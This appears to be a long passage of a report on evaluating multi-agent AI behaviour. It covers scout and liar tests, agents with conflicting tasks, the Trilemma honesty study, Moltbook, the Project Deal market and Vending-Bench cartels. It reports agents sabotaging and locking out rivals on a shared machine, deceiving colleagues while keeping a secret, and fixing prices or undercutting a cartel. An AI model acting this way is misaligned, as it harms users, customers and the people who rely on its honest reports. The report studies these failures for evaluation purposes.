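Another of Anthropic's experiments tested how agents handle false reports. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts described overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could in principle find the liar, because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.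 Newer models generally came closer to a rule that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it.

Agents do better on the hidden-profile task when they listen to a lone dissenter, but trusting the wrong one hurts their results on the scout task. As Anthropic points out, making agents generally more sceptical would improve their results on one task and worsen them on the other. Mythos 5 did well on both, which suggests that a model can get better at telling whom to trust. A company that tests its agents on only one of these tasks could easily train them to be too trusting or too suspicious.

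Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, combined both problems in one task. Five agents each saw some of an object's moves, and together they had enough information to work out where it ended up. One agent knew the final location. When all five were honest, a majority of the other four identified the location correctly in 72.5 per cent of 360 runs. When the agent that knew the location lied about it, a majority of the other four were correct in 14.2 per cent.

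Some of this fall may have come from losing the key witness's true report rather than from agents believing the false one. About half of the failed runs ended with no agreed location, and the other half ended with a majority for the false location. Still, honest agents kept repeating the false report after the liar had left the discussion, just as the stubborn agents' influence in the opinion study persisted after they were removed.

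Agents sometimes follow bad advice even when they are capable of recognising it as bad. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that capable models followed both helpful and malicious advisers even though they could evaluate the proposed actions. Its remedy is to have the agent assess the proposed action in a separate context, without the adviser's arguments. The invoice company could do something similar by asking a fresh copy of the agent to judge the documents before it sees anyone else's opinion.

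### Agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also obstruct one another when all of them are honest and doing what their users asked. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could control, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

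With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce that all three accepted. The rest were never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or were never settled.

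An episode's ending can hide much of what happened before it. In some episodes, the Mythos agents locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. A truce can also leave users worse off. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over whose version performed best, and one agent considered which measures would look neutral while favouring its own language. The losers then abandoned the task their users had given them. The users had no say in this, but an experimenter who recorded only the truce would count the episode as a success.

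Anthropic says something it saw in deployment inspired the design, but it doesn't describe the incident, so outsiders can't check how closely the experiment resembles it. A single incident also doesn't show how often deployed agents fight over a machine.

The set-up also gave each agent unusual control over the shared machine, enough to shut the others out, which an office could prevent by limiting permissions. The three agents were copies, so they may have escalated together partly because they reasoned alike. A comparison group of three agents with compatible tasks would make the experiment more informative. If those agents also turned on one another after finding unexplained changes to their work, the cause would be the interference rather than the clash of goals. In the study by Mediratta and colleagues, contradictory requests led to a much less dramatic failure, in which the combined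 code usually satisfied one user and not the other. However, those requests had a solution that suited both users.

### Honesty, confidentiality and the task

A single agent's instructions may conflict. Suppose the invoice company is short of cash and has told its agent to keep this private. A supplier's agent asks why a payment is late and threatens to stop deliveries. The company's agent can tell the truth, keep the secret or invent a reason that keeps the goods coming, but it may not find an honest answer that both protects the secret and prevents the supplier from stopping deliveries.

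Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built an experiment around this kind of conflict in *Trilemma*. The personal agents of four employees at a simulated company have to divide up the next round of work. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, who has harassed them, but the skills each task needs mean that one of them has to. The agents learn about the harassment from private messages and are instructed not to reveal such things, but a chair keeps asking for the real obstacle. An agent can deceive the others, disclose the secret, refuse to explain, or give in and accept the task with Bob.

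Taraz and colleagues ran seven open-weight models ten times each, which gave 140 agents in Alice's or Carol's position. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those misled the others. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 said only true things but gave a reason other than the real one. No one had told any of the agents to deceive. Most of the deception didn't achieve its purpose, since only 16 of the 70 runs ended with every task properly staffed.

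Telling agents to keep information confidential reduced leaks but made deception more common. With no such instruction, 71 per cent of agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob, compared with 29 per cent under the standard instruction and 1 per cent under a strict one. The share of agents that avoided deception fell from 38 per cent without an instruction to 20 and 21 per cent with the two versions. Measuring only leaks would have missed the increase in deception.

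A model's honesty in one version also did not predict its honesty in another. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement. In a variant, a colleague's request for a meeting gave Alice's agent a ready-made excuse, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 8 of 10 runs. When agents had no private reason to avoid Bob, they usually just asked to move the meeting, which is good evidence that those using the excuse knew it was flimsy.

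The rates come from one scenario, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the same rates hold elsewhere. The scenario also removed the usual ways to avoid the decision. Agents had instructions not to hand it to someone else, and the only other colleague who could have taken the task was unavailable. An invoice agent that can pass a difficult question to a manager may seldom face that choice. Some models often suspected a test, but the researchers found that this did not suppress the deception.

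### What to add to an experiment

The company can add hidden information and competing goals to its own test one at a time. Each addition needs a comparison test that differs only in lacking that condition.

| Change | Comparison | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Only one agent can open the decisive document | Every agent can open it | The fact never comes up, or it comes up and no verdict changes |
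| Seven peers repeat one peer's verdict, and the record shows this | Seven peers read the documents separately | The agent yields equally often in both |
| The majority is right in some cases and wrong in others | The agent's verdict alone | Fewer wrong revisions, but just as many lost corrections |
| One source gives false reports at a known rate | The same source is honest, or absent | Other agents repeat the false report after the source has gone |
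| Informed agents act on their own judgement | Scripted informed agents always act correctly | The group succeeds only with the script |
| Two agents have incompatible instructions | Their instructions are compatible | Agents undo each other's work or lock each other out; one user's request disappears |
| An agent has a private reason and must explain itself | It has no private reason | It gives an explanation that contradicts documents it has read |

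Most of these signs appear in the messages rather than in the final vote, so the company has to keep full transcripts and a list of what each agent could see. It can then trace each important fact by noting who mentions it first, who repeats it and whether it is still part of the discussion at the end. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Deliberative Illusion* that groups can lose facts in discussion even as their positions converge, and that people often take the resulting consensus for success. Quick agreement is especially suspect. In the hidden-profile tasks, agents running weaker models tended to agree before the private facts had come out, whereas those running the best models noted when another agent's point was new to them and asked what else was missing.

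After testing the changes separately, the company should test combinations of those it expects to occur together. Of the three models that Yan and colleagues tested, Grok 4.5 found the truth most often when every agent was honest and least often when one of them lied. A company that looked only at the honest runs would have chosen the model that did worst with a liar present.

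## Comparing with a public network of deployed agents

Even after varying stakes, information and goals in its own tests, a company may still not know how agents behave when no experimenter has arranged the situation. The largest public record of such behaviour comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works like Reddit, with agents posting in communities called submolts and commenting and voting on one another's posts. People can only read. If deployed agents follow one another as readily as the agents in the opinion study did, some sign of it should appear on Moltbook.

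### How an agent joins and what it sees

Most of Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's machine and wakes it at regular intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent joins. The owner installs a file from Moltbook, and a person confirms the registration by email and with a post on X. The file instructs the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it each time it wakes. Moltbook cut the interval from a few hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

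The owner also chooses the model, writes a file describing the agent's personality, and sets its rules and memory. Outsiders can't see any of this. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) compared six months of Moltbook with six months of early Reddit in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, and they acknowledge that they generally don't know which models, prompts or memory systems the accounts use.

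Nobody has published a log of what each agent read. One research team gave its agents a checklist with instructions to look at their notifications and the 25 newest posts, comment on three that interested them, upvote what they liked, and write a post if they had something to say. Other agents' checklists differ, but most probably see a small and constantly changing part of the site.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents up to 6 October. Nearly 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week of the launch, but the weekly number later fell to less than a tenth of that. Many of the studies below use data from the first few weeks, so they describe a surge of new agents rather than a settled community.

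### A stable average and unresponsive members

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether Moltbook's agents grew more alike, using 290,251 posts written up to 8 February. They converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers, so that posts about similar subjects were close together. They measured the similarity of two posts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the posts have little in common.

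They then averaged the vectors for each day. After the first few days, the daily averages were almost identical, but individual posts stayed quite different from one another. These two results fit together easily. If every vector has length 1, then

average similarity between posts on two days = L₁ × L₂ × similarity of the two daily averages

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the daily averages. A daily average is short when the posts point in many directions. If both lengths were 0.4, the posts would have an average similarity of only 0.16 even though the daily averages pointed exactly the same way.

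Any large group that keeps writing about the same range of subjects will produce a stable average, even if no member reads what the others write. The stable average is therefore not evidence for or against agents influencing one another. The tests on individual agents are more informative.

One of these tests asked whether agents adapted to votes. It took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. It then checked whether the next ten posts moved towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones:

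net progress = increase in distance from the low-scoring posts − increase in distance from the high-scoring posts

The results centred on zero and looked almost the same after the researchers randomly shuffled the scores, which removes any link between votes and content.

Another test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on somebody's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's posts became no more similar to the one it had commented on, and the changes were much the same when the researchers used a random post from the same day for comparison. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

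The shuffled scores and random posts are good controls, but agents can adapt to votes only if their posts receive some. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 per cent of posts received no upvotes and that there were almost no downvotes. The three best and three worst of ten posts may therefore often have had nearly equal scores. The test on comments also needs agents with at least 40 posts, while the average agent wrote about seven in the first month.

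The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential members or notable posts. Only one got recommendations that pointed to real accounts or posts. But 30 got no comments, so this is weak evidence that the agents lacked a shared view.

### Human-like totals and missing votes

Moltbook's overall statistics look much more like those of a human community. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts get a large share of the comments, and that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as earlier researchers found on Twitter.

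The clearest difference is in how upvotes increase with comments. On Moltbook, the average number of upvotes grows as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, while on Reddit the exponent is about 1. A discussion with ten times as many comments therefore gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit but only about six times as many on Moltbook. The researchers tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes or contentious subjects could explain the gap. None did, and the Moltbook exponent stayed between 0.755 and 0.873 across these tests.

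Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents rarely upvote because their checklist included an instruction to comment but didn't make upvoting an explicit step. That can explain why 97.3 per cent of comments have no upvotes. It can't by itself explain the exponent, because if agents were equally reluctant to vote everywhere, every count would fall by the same proportion and the exponent would stay at 1. The cause may be that a few agents write many of the comments in long discussions but can presumably vote only once each, though nobody has established the cause.

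De Marzo and colleagues attribute the human-like patterns to agents following majorities and favouring popular content. The totals are weak evidence for this, because very different individual behaviour can produce the same totals. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced a public wiki's similarly uneven spread of attention with simulated agents that picked at random from the last 100 edits and had no preference for popular pages.

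In all the studies, Moltbook's agents rarely converse. *Form Without Function* found that only 3.3 per cent of the links between commenters and authors ran in both directions, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. In 85.6 per cent of discussions, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts.

Some of this may come from the checklist rather than from the models. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instructions to compare behaviour before and after six changes. When Moltbook limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. General advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had little effect until it became a step in the checklist.

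These comparisons lack a control group of agents that kept the old instructions, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons. If Moltbook's server enforced the limit, the drop also isn't evidence of what the agents would have chosen to do. Still, an agent can't conform to colleagues' answers it never looks at, and a single line in a checklist can determine whether it looks. An invoice agent whose software displays all its colleagues' verdicts may behave quite differently from one that has to look them up.

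### Do agents respond to rewards?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (*MoltNet*, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Li, Li and Zhou. Using a month of data on 148,000 agents, they report that agents respond strongly to social rewards. For 9,214 agents with a written persona, they compared what each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post. After that post, 71 per cent of these agents moved away from their persona, and the average similarity between persona and posts fell from 0.345 to 0.256.

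This comparison has no control group, and agents drifted from their personas anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. A craze for minting a platform currency also produced 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February. An agent that joined in after its most popular post would seem to have abandoned its persona, even if votes had no effect. Feng and colleagues could check this by measuring the drift after a random post from each agent's history instead of its most popular one.

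They also report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post. Among the agents with the highest karma (a running total of approval), about 60 per cent of posts came after it, and the share fell to about 35 per cent among agents with much less. But suppose votes have no effect and the best post is equally likely to be any of an agent's n posts. On average, the share that comes after it is then

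(n − 1) ÷ 2n

which is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and close to 50 per cent for an agent with many. The 35 per cent is therefore about what chance would produce among agents that post three or four times. The 60 per cent is higher than chance predicts, but it could arise because posts attracted more votes during the busy launch, which would place many agents' best posts early in their histories.

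The evidence that agents don't adapt to votes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do, at least for the period up to 8 February.

*MoltNet* has better evidence that agents react to one another in other ways. When minting posts spread into communities about other subjects, agents objected to the craze in 305 of the 886 posts that discussed it there. The test by Li and colleagues might not detect such a reaction, because an agent can complain once and then return to its usual subjects.

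Feng and colleagues also found a clear recurring style of post in 130 of 189 communities, which they interpret as conformity to local norms. *Form Without Function* reports that 92.5 per cent of communities cover nearly every topic in similar proportions. Di Ciocco and colleagues' comparison with early Reddit helps reconcile these results. Posts within a Moltbook community resemble one another more than posts within an early Reddit community did, but the communities are less distinct. Agents with similar models and instructions could produce this pattern without influencing each other, just as 18 agents in Anthropic's software project chose the same branch name.

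### Who is writing the posts

All these results could be misleading if people wrote many of the posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered. A flaw in the site also let people post as any agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every one of 106,916 linked X accounts controlled a single agent, and concluded there were no bot farms. But 71 per cent of those accounts had a default picture and no biography, so one person could have opened many of them.

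An agent that a person has only configured is a fair comparison, because the invoice company's staff will also choose a model and write instructions for it. The comparison isn't fair if the owner dictates the agent's posts, because they then show how the owner responds to other agents.

*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to distinguish autonomous agents from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who prompts it will make those intervals less regular. The paper uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Four intervals of four hours give 0, while three of one hour and one of 13 hours give 1.3. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5, which the paper classifies as autonomous, and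 54.8 per cent scored above 1, which it classifies as human-influenced. The other 29.9 per cent fell between these thresholds, and 82 per cent of all authors had posted too little to classify.

The trouble is that an agent can decide for itself whether to post when it wakes. If it posts with probability p each time, independently of earlier decisions, its coefficient is

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts one in every five times it wakes scores 0.89 with no human involved. To score below 0.5, it would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. Moltbook also changed the checklist on 5 February, during the 14 days of data, which adds to the problem. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then exactly every 30 minutes for five days would score 1.24, and the method would class it as human-influenced.

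Irregular timing doesn't require a person, because a program that works in bursts can also look irregular. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular intervals in 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of their study, and most of these agents were obviously automated. The busiest typically acted 0.012 seconds after its previous action. The study's figures don't transfer directly, because it counted comments as well as posts and used a different threshold.

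*The Moltbook Illusion* validates the method using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that agents with irregular timing had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show that those owners wrote the posts, since every agent needed a person to reconnect it.

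The paper also reports that none of six viral episodes, including a religion built on crustacean symbolism, began with a clearly autonomous agent. However, only four of the originators had timing that could be classified. If 15.3 per cent of agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

The method therefore can't measure what share of Moltbook was human, but the paper shows that a few operators could distort the network's totals. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments collected in the early period, nearly all on one day. Researchers should count agents rather than comments, and check whether their results also hold among the agents with regular timing. If those agents are as unresponsive to votes as the rest, human ghostwriting is unlikely to explain the result.

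### Assigning the configuration

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by running their own agents on the site. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents there for a week, waking each about 400 times. One agent had the default settings. Four others differed from it in personality, four in the model, and four in their rules and memory. All 13 had the same checklist.

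Personality had the largest effect on how much the agents wrote. Posts and comments averaged from 9 words for an agent told to speak rarely to 261 for one designed to explain things, compared with 92 for the default agent. The four alternative models averaged 96 to 216 words, and the agents with altered rules averaged 66 to 93. An agent told to be argumentative used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the default agent.

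Assignment supports stronger conclusions than observation because the owner's tastes can't affect the comparison. On Moltbook in general, an owner who likes debate may choose a talkative model, write an argumentative personality and send the agent to a philosophy community. If that agent writes long posts, an observer can't tell which choice caused this. Wilson and colleagues changed one of these choices and kept the others the same, on the same site in the same week.

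With only one agent in each condition, though, some of the differences may be due to chance. Removing memory from a cautious agent raised the number of communities it visited from 4 to 11, but removing it from a more independent agent lowered the number from 8 to 5. The researchers suggest that agents without memory explore more because they form no habits, but this fits only the first result. Settling the question would take more agents in each condition, because the four hundred sessions of a single agent depend on one another.

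The prompts also differed slightly. The message that woke the default agent included an instruction to act according to its personality file, while agents on the four other models received only an instruction to engage with the platform. Comparisons among those four models are therefore less confounded than comparisons between them and the default agent.

The study shows that an agent's configuration can strongly affect its behaviour in a public setting. It doesn't measure conformity, because the researchers assigned the agents' settings but didn't control what the agents saw of one another.

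### Whether the network contradicts the laboratory

In the opinion study, agents usually moved towards the majority, while agents on Moltbook barely changed what they posted in response to votes or to the posts they had commented on. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different behaviour. Agents in the opinion study saw everyone's current opinion and chose between two options, whereas agents on Moltbook probably saw a few recent posts and could write about anything.

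A Moltbook agent could agree with every post it comments on and then go back to writing about its usual subjects. It would be extremely conformist in the laboratory sense but would score zero in the test by Li and colleagues. Their vectors also mainly capture a post's topic, so an agent that changed sides on gun control but kept writing about it might show little movement.

The wiki study comes closer to the laboratory measure, because its records show what each agent could see before it wrote. In May and June 2026, agents taking a timed test for OpenAI began using a small public wiki to pass information to one another. Each lasted about an hour and kept no memory. When there were two ways to write the same thing, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round, an agent's chance of using form A was about

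P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here ρ is the share of A among the visible examples, μ_A is the chance of writing A when only B is visible, and μ_B is the chance of writing B when only A is visible. The sum μ_A + μ_B averaged 0.09 for names coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits, such as capitalising a word.

So deployed agents do copy what they see, but their response curve has a different shape from the one in the opinion study. If we plot the opinion study's curve against the share of agents holding A, its steepest slope is β, and a group can become trapped only when β is above 1. The wiki agents' slope is always below 1, so they don't exaggerate the majority. If μ_A and μ_B are both 0.045 and 90 per cent of the visible examples are B, an agent writes A about 14 per cent of the time. That is more than A's 10 per cent share, so A's share gradually rises. A group like this can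 stay near a bad convention for a long time, but it can't become trapped there because it has only one resting point.

This comparison is also imperfect, because the choice between "R4" and "#4" has no right answer and nobody assigned the agents to pages. Agents on the same page often shared a task, which might have suggested some of the wording. We can tell from the records what was visible to an agent, but not what it read. Still, in 348 cases where the page and the recent edits elsewhere favoured different forms, the agent followed the page 72 per cent of the time, as we would expect if it was copying the text in front of it.

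### An experiment that compares like with like

A proper comparison would give the same agents the same question in both settings. The table shows what would have to change.

| | Opinion study | Li and colleagues on Moltbook | Matched experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | One of two opinions | A post on any subject | A reply that takes one of two sides |
| What the agent sees | Every other agent's opinion | Unknown, probably a few posts | Real replies, in proportions the researchers set |
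| What counts as a response | The answer to that prompt | The subject of the next 10 or 20 posts | The side taken in that reply, and in another a day later |
| Comparison | Groups with a different starting split | Shuffled scores, or a random post | The same question with other proportions, or with no replies |
| Agents | Copies of one model | Unknown models and instructions | Models and personalities assigned at random |

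Researchers could run this without controlling Moltbook, because they control the software between the site and their own agents. They would pick real discussions of a two-sided question that already have plenty of replies on each side. When one of their agents opened a discussion, the software would show it 20 of those replies, with a randomly chosen 2, 10 or 18 supporting side A. Some agents would see no replies. The agent would then follow its ordinary checklist and write a reply. Judges who didn't know what it had seen would record which side it took, if any.

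The software would hold the reply back instead of publishing it. The agent wouldn't know this when it wrote, and no other agent could react to the reply, so each decision would be independent of the others. Fresh copies of the same agents would answer the same questions in the opinion study's format, as a bare list with the same proportions. This would produce two curves for each model, showing how the chance of choosing A depends on A's visible share.

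If the curves differed, two more versions would help explain why. One would add the reasons from the real replies to the bare list. The other would show the full discussion but have the agent only name a side. Having the agent reply a day later to a new discussion of the same question, with no other replies visible, would show whether the influence lasted. This is closer to what Li and colleagues tested.

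To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30 and 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 360 independent decisions in each group. They would need more if several decisions came from the same agent or discussion. To study whole groups, they would have to publish the replies with the site's permission. Each discussion would count as one observation, however many replies it contained.

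The invoice company could use whichever version resembles its own software. If its agents see only a column of marks, the results from the bare list are the better guide, even if agents on Moltbook turn out to ignore one another. If each mark comes with a note explaining it, the company should give more weight to the results from full discussions.

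## Comparing with agents that trade real goods and money

An agent that wants to sell a bicycle has to reach an agreement with a buyer, whereas an agent on Moltbook loses nothing by ignoring the other agents. Trading also produces prices and sales that researchers can compare with those in a simulation. Two such comparisons are possible so far. Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings, and those trades can be compared with earlier simulations of similar bargaining. Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI models, runs both simulated vending machines and real shops, which can be compared with each other.

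### A market in which one run counted

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods among 69 employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for a few minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods on Slack, haggled, and closed deals without consulting the employees.

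Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In runs B and C, each employee's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only run A's deals were binding. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and handed over the goods.

An item sold for $2.68 more on average when the seller's agent was Opus rather than Haiku, and for $2.45 less when the buyer's agent was Opus. These differences are 13 and 12 per cent of the average price, $20.05. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the employees' own goods and bargaining habits are unlikely to explain the gap. But the deals weren't randomly assigned, and the company points out that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, which would help their owners without showing that the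 agents haggled better.

When both sides upgrade, the two effects almost cancel out, and the price rises by only 23 cents. A company that buys a stronger model for its negotiations can therefore expect to benefit mainly when its suppliers don't have one.

The employees didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point fairness scale with a midpoint of 4, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. The invoice company would have to compare prices to find out whether its agents bargain badly, because its staff might not notice.

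### Where simulated bargaining agreed

Anthropic cites one simulated study that agrees with these results. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle in pairs over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Stronger models got better deals in both roles. Compared with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, buyers with weaker models paid up to about 2 per cent more, and sellers with weaker models received 9.5 per cent less on average.

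The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in the real market, but it was less accurate about the effect's size and about which side's model mattered more. When Zhu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and changed the buyer's model, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 14.9 when they kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer and changed the seller's model. In Project Deal, the buyer's and seller's models mattered about equally.

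Several differences could explain this. The simulated deals in the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 averaged about $1.4 million, against $20 in the office. The models were also different. The simulated buyer faced a single seller and a published retail price, whereas an office seller could attract several bidders. For example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. When a Haiku agent offered the same ruby, it asked $40 and accepted $35. A researcher could test whether competition between buyers matters by adding rival buyers to the simulation.

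### Where it seemed to disagree

Project Deal found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Sellers who gave this instruction received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage fell to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave it paid an estimated 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference well within the range of chance.

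The figures for buyers don't firmly support Anthropic's conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions. The estimate of 56 cents and its p-value of 0.778 imply a standard error of about $2 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers more than Opus did. The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have wanted different goods or differed in other ways.

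Anthropic cites *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) as being in tension with its own study. Imas and colleagues had people write instructions for agents that bargained on their behalf, and found that who wrote the instructions mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. They call the skill involved "machine fluency".

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, because they varied different things. According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, participants bargained over cars and could practise writing prompts beforehand. Poor prompts set rigid limits such as a maximum price, while good ones explained the goal and a strategy. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and the answers informed the agents' prompts, which probably removed much of the difference between skilled and unskilled prompt writers. Anthropic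 then grouped the employees only by whether they had asked for aggression, which doesn't show whether an agent's strategy was good.

The employees' instructions did matter in one respect, because the asking prices were themselves instructions and accounted for most of the extra $6. Project Deal therefore doesn't show that the invoice company can neglect its agents' prompts. The company could find out how much prompts matter in its own negotiations by randomly assigning a few complete strategies, including different opening offers, to the same model.

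### What hiding the binding run achieved

Anthropic didn't tell the employees which run was binding until they had completed a survey about all four. This gave them a reason to take every run seriously, since any run could have determined who took home the snowboard. The effect on the agents is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't report what it told them about the four runs.

Agents in runs A and D had equal reason to think their deals were binding, because any mention of the other runs in their instructions would have given both the same reason for doubt. Hiding which run was binding therefore didn't vary what the agents believed, so the design can't show whether agents bargain differently when they think the goods are real. The real exchange couldn't affect their bargaining either, because it took place after the market had closed.

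Some agents may have treated the market as role-play. One apologised for a slow reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a person on the internet rather than acting as an agent for one. Another agent openly described itself as Claude and bought 19 ping-pong balls as a gift to itself. To test whether believing the deals were real affected the agents' behaviour, Anthropic would have to tell a random half of them that their deals were binding and the rest that they were practising.

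Comparing the two all-Opus runs would still help measure chance variation. Anthropic doesn't report this comparison, but the published totals allow a rough one. The four runs produced 782 deals, and dgallitelli's summary of the technical appendix lists 364 from the mixed runs, which leaves 418 for the all-Opus runs. If all these counts use the same definition of a deal, run A had 186 and run D had 232.

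The 46 extra deals in run D probably had nothing to do with stakes. Employees could watch run A on Slack but not run D, though they couldn't intervene in either. The software also called on agents in random order, so an early sale in one run might never have occurred in the other. The difference is about 1.3 deals per person, counting both purchases and sales. Having Opus instead of Haiku added about two deals per person, which is not much more. The estimate for Opus is still reliable, because Anthropic compared each person's results under the two models, and adjusting for differences between the runs barely changed it. A company that tested each model in a separate market couldn't distinguish the effect of the model from differences between the markets.

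Project Deal doesn't test collusion, because most sellers offered one-off items and had few direct competitors to fix prices with. Vending machines that sell the same drinks are a better test.

### Cartels among simulated vending machines

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' main simulation, in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers and deals with disruptions. In the Arena version, several agents each run a machine at the same location. They can email one another, but nobody instructs them to collude. Customers in this version almost always choose the cheapest product, as in Anthropic's pricing experiments.

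In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in five Arena runs. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations that the company uses internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in ten. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that Fable 5 colludes more. Andon Labs also found that Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8. Relative to the number of emails each model sent, Fable 5's rate of emails about coordination was still more than twice as high.

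The number of cartels doesn't measure how much customers lost. A study could count collusion when agents propose an agreement, accept it, keep to it or succeed in raising prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a case that included all four steps. Opus 4.8 agreed to a rival's plan, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later noted that the collusion had held.

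In an Arena test in July 2026, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle and then immediately charged $2.14, according to a news report quoted by Reece (2026). Each bottle cost the agents $1.50, so Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to attract customers from both rivals. The cartel arguably failed for the rivals, but customers who paid $2.14 still paid almost the agreed price.

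These rates also change from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel in the five runs with Fable 5, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one. Training is one likely reason. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that Anthropic traced its models' misconduct in Arena to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and that the misconduct disappeared when Anthropic left out this training for Opus 4.8. But Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and saw none of the earlier deception. Small changes to the prompt can also affect collusion, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in a laboratory pricing game in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. A collusion rate for one Claude model is therefore a poor estimate for the next, even if the company changes nothing else.

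### "Customers are part of the simulation anyway"

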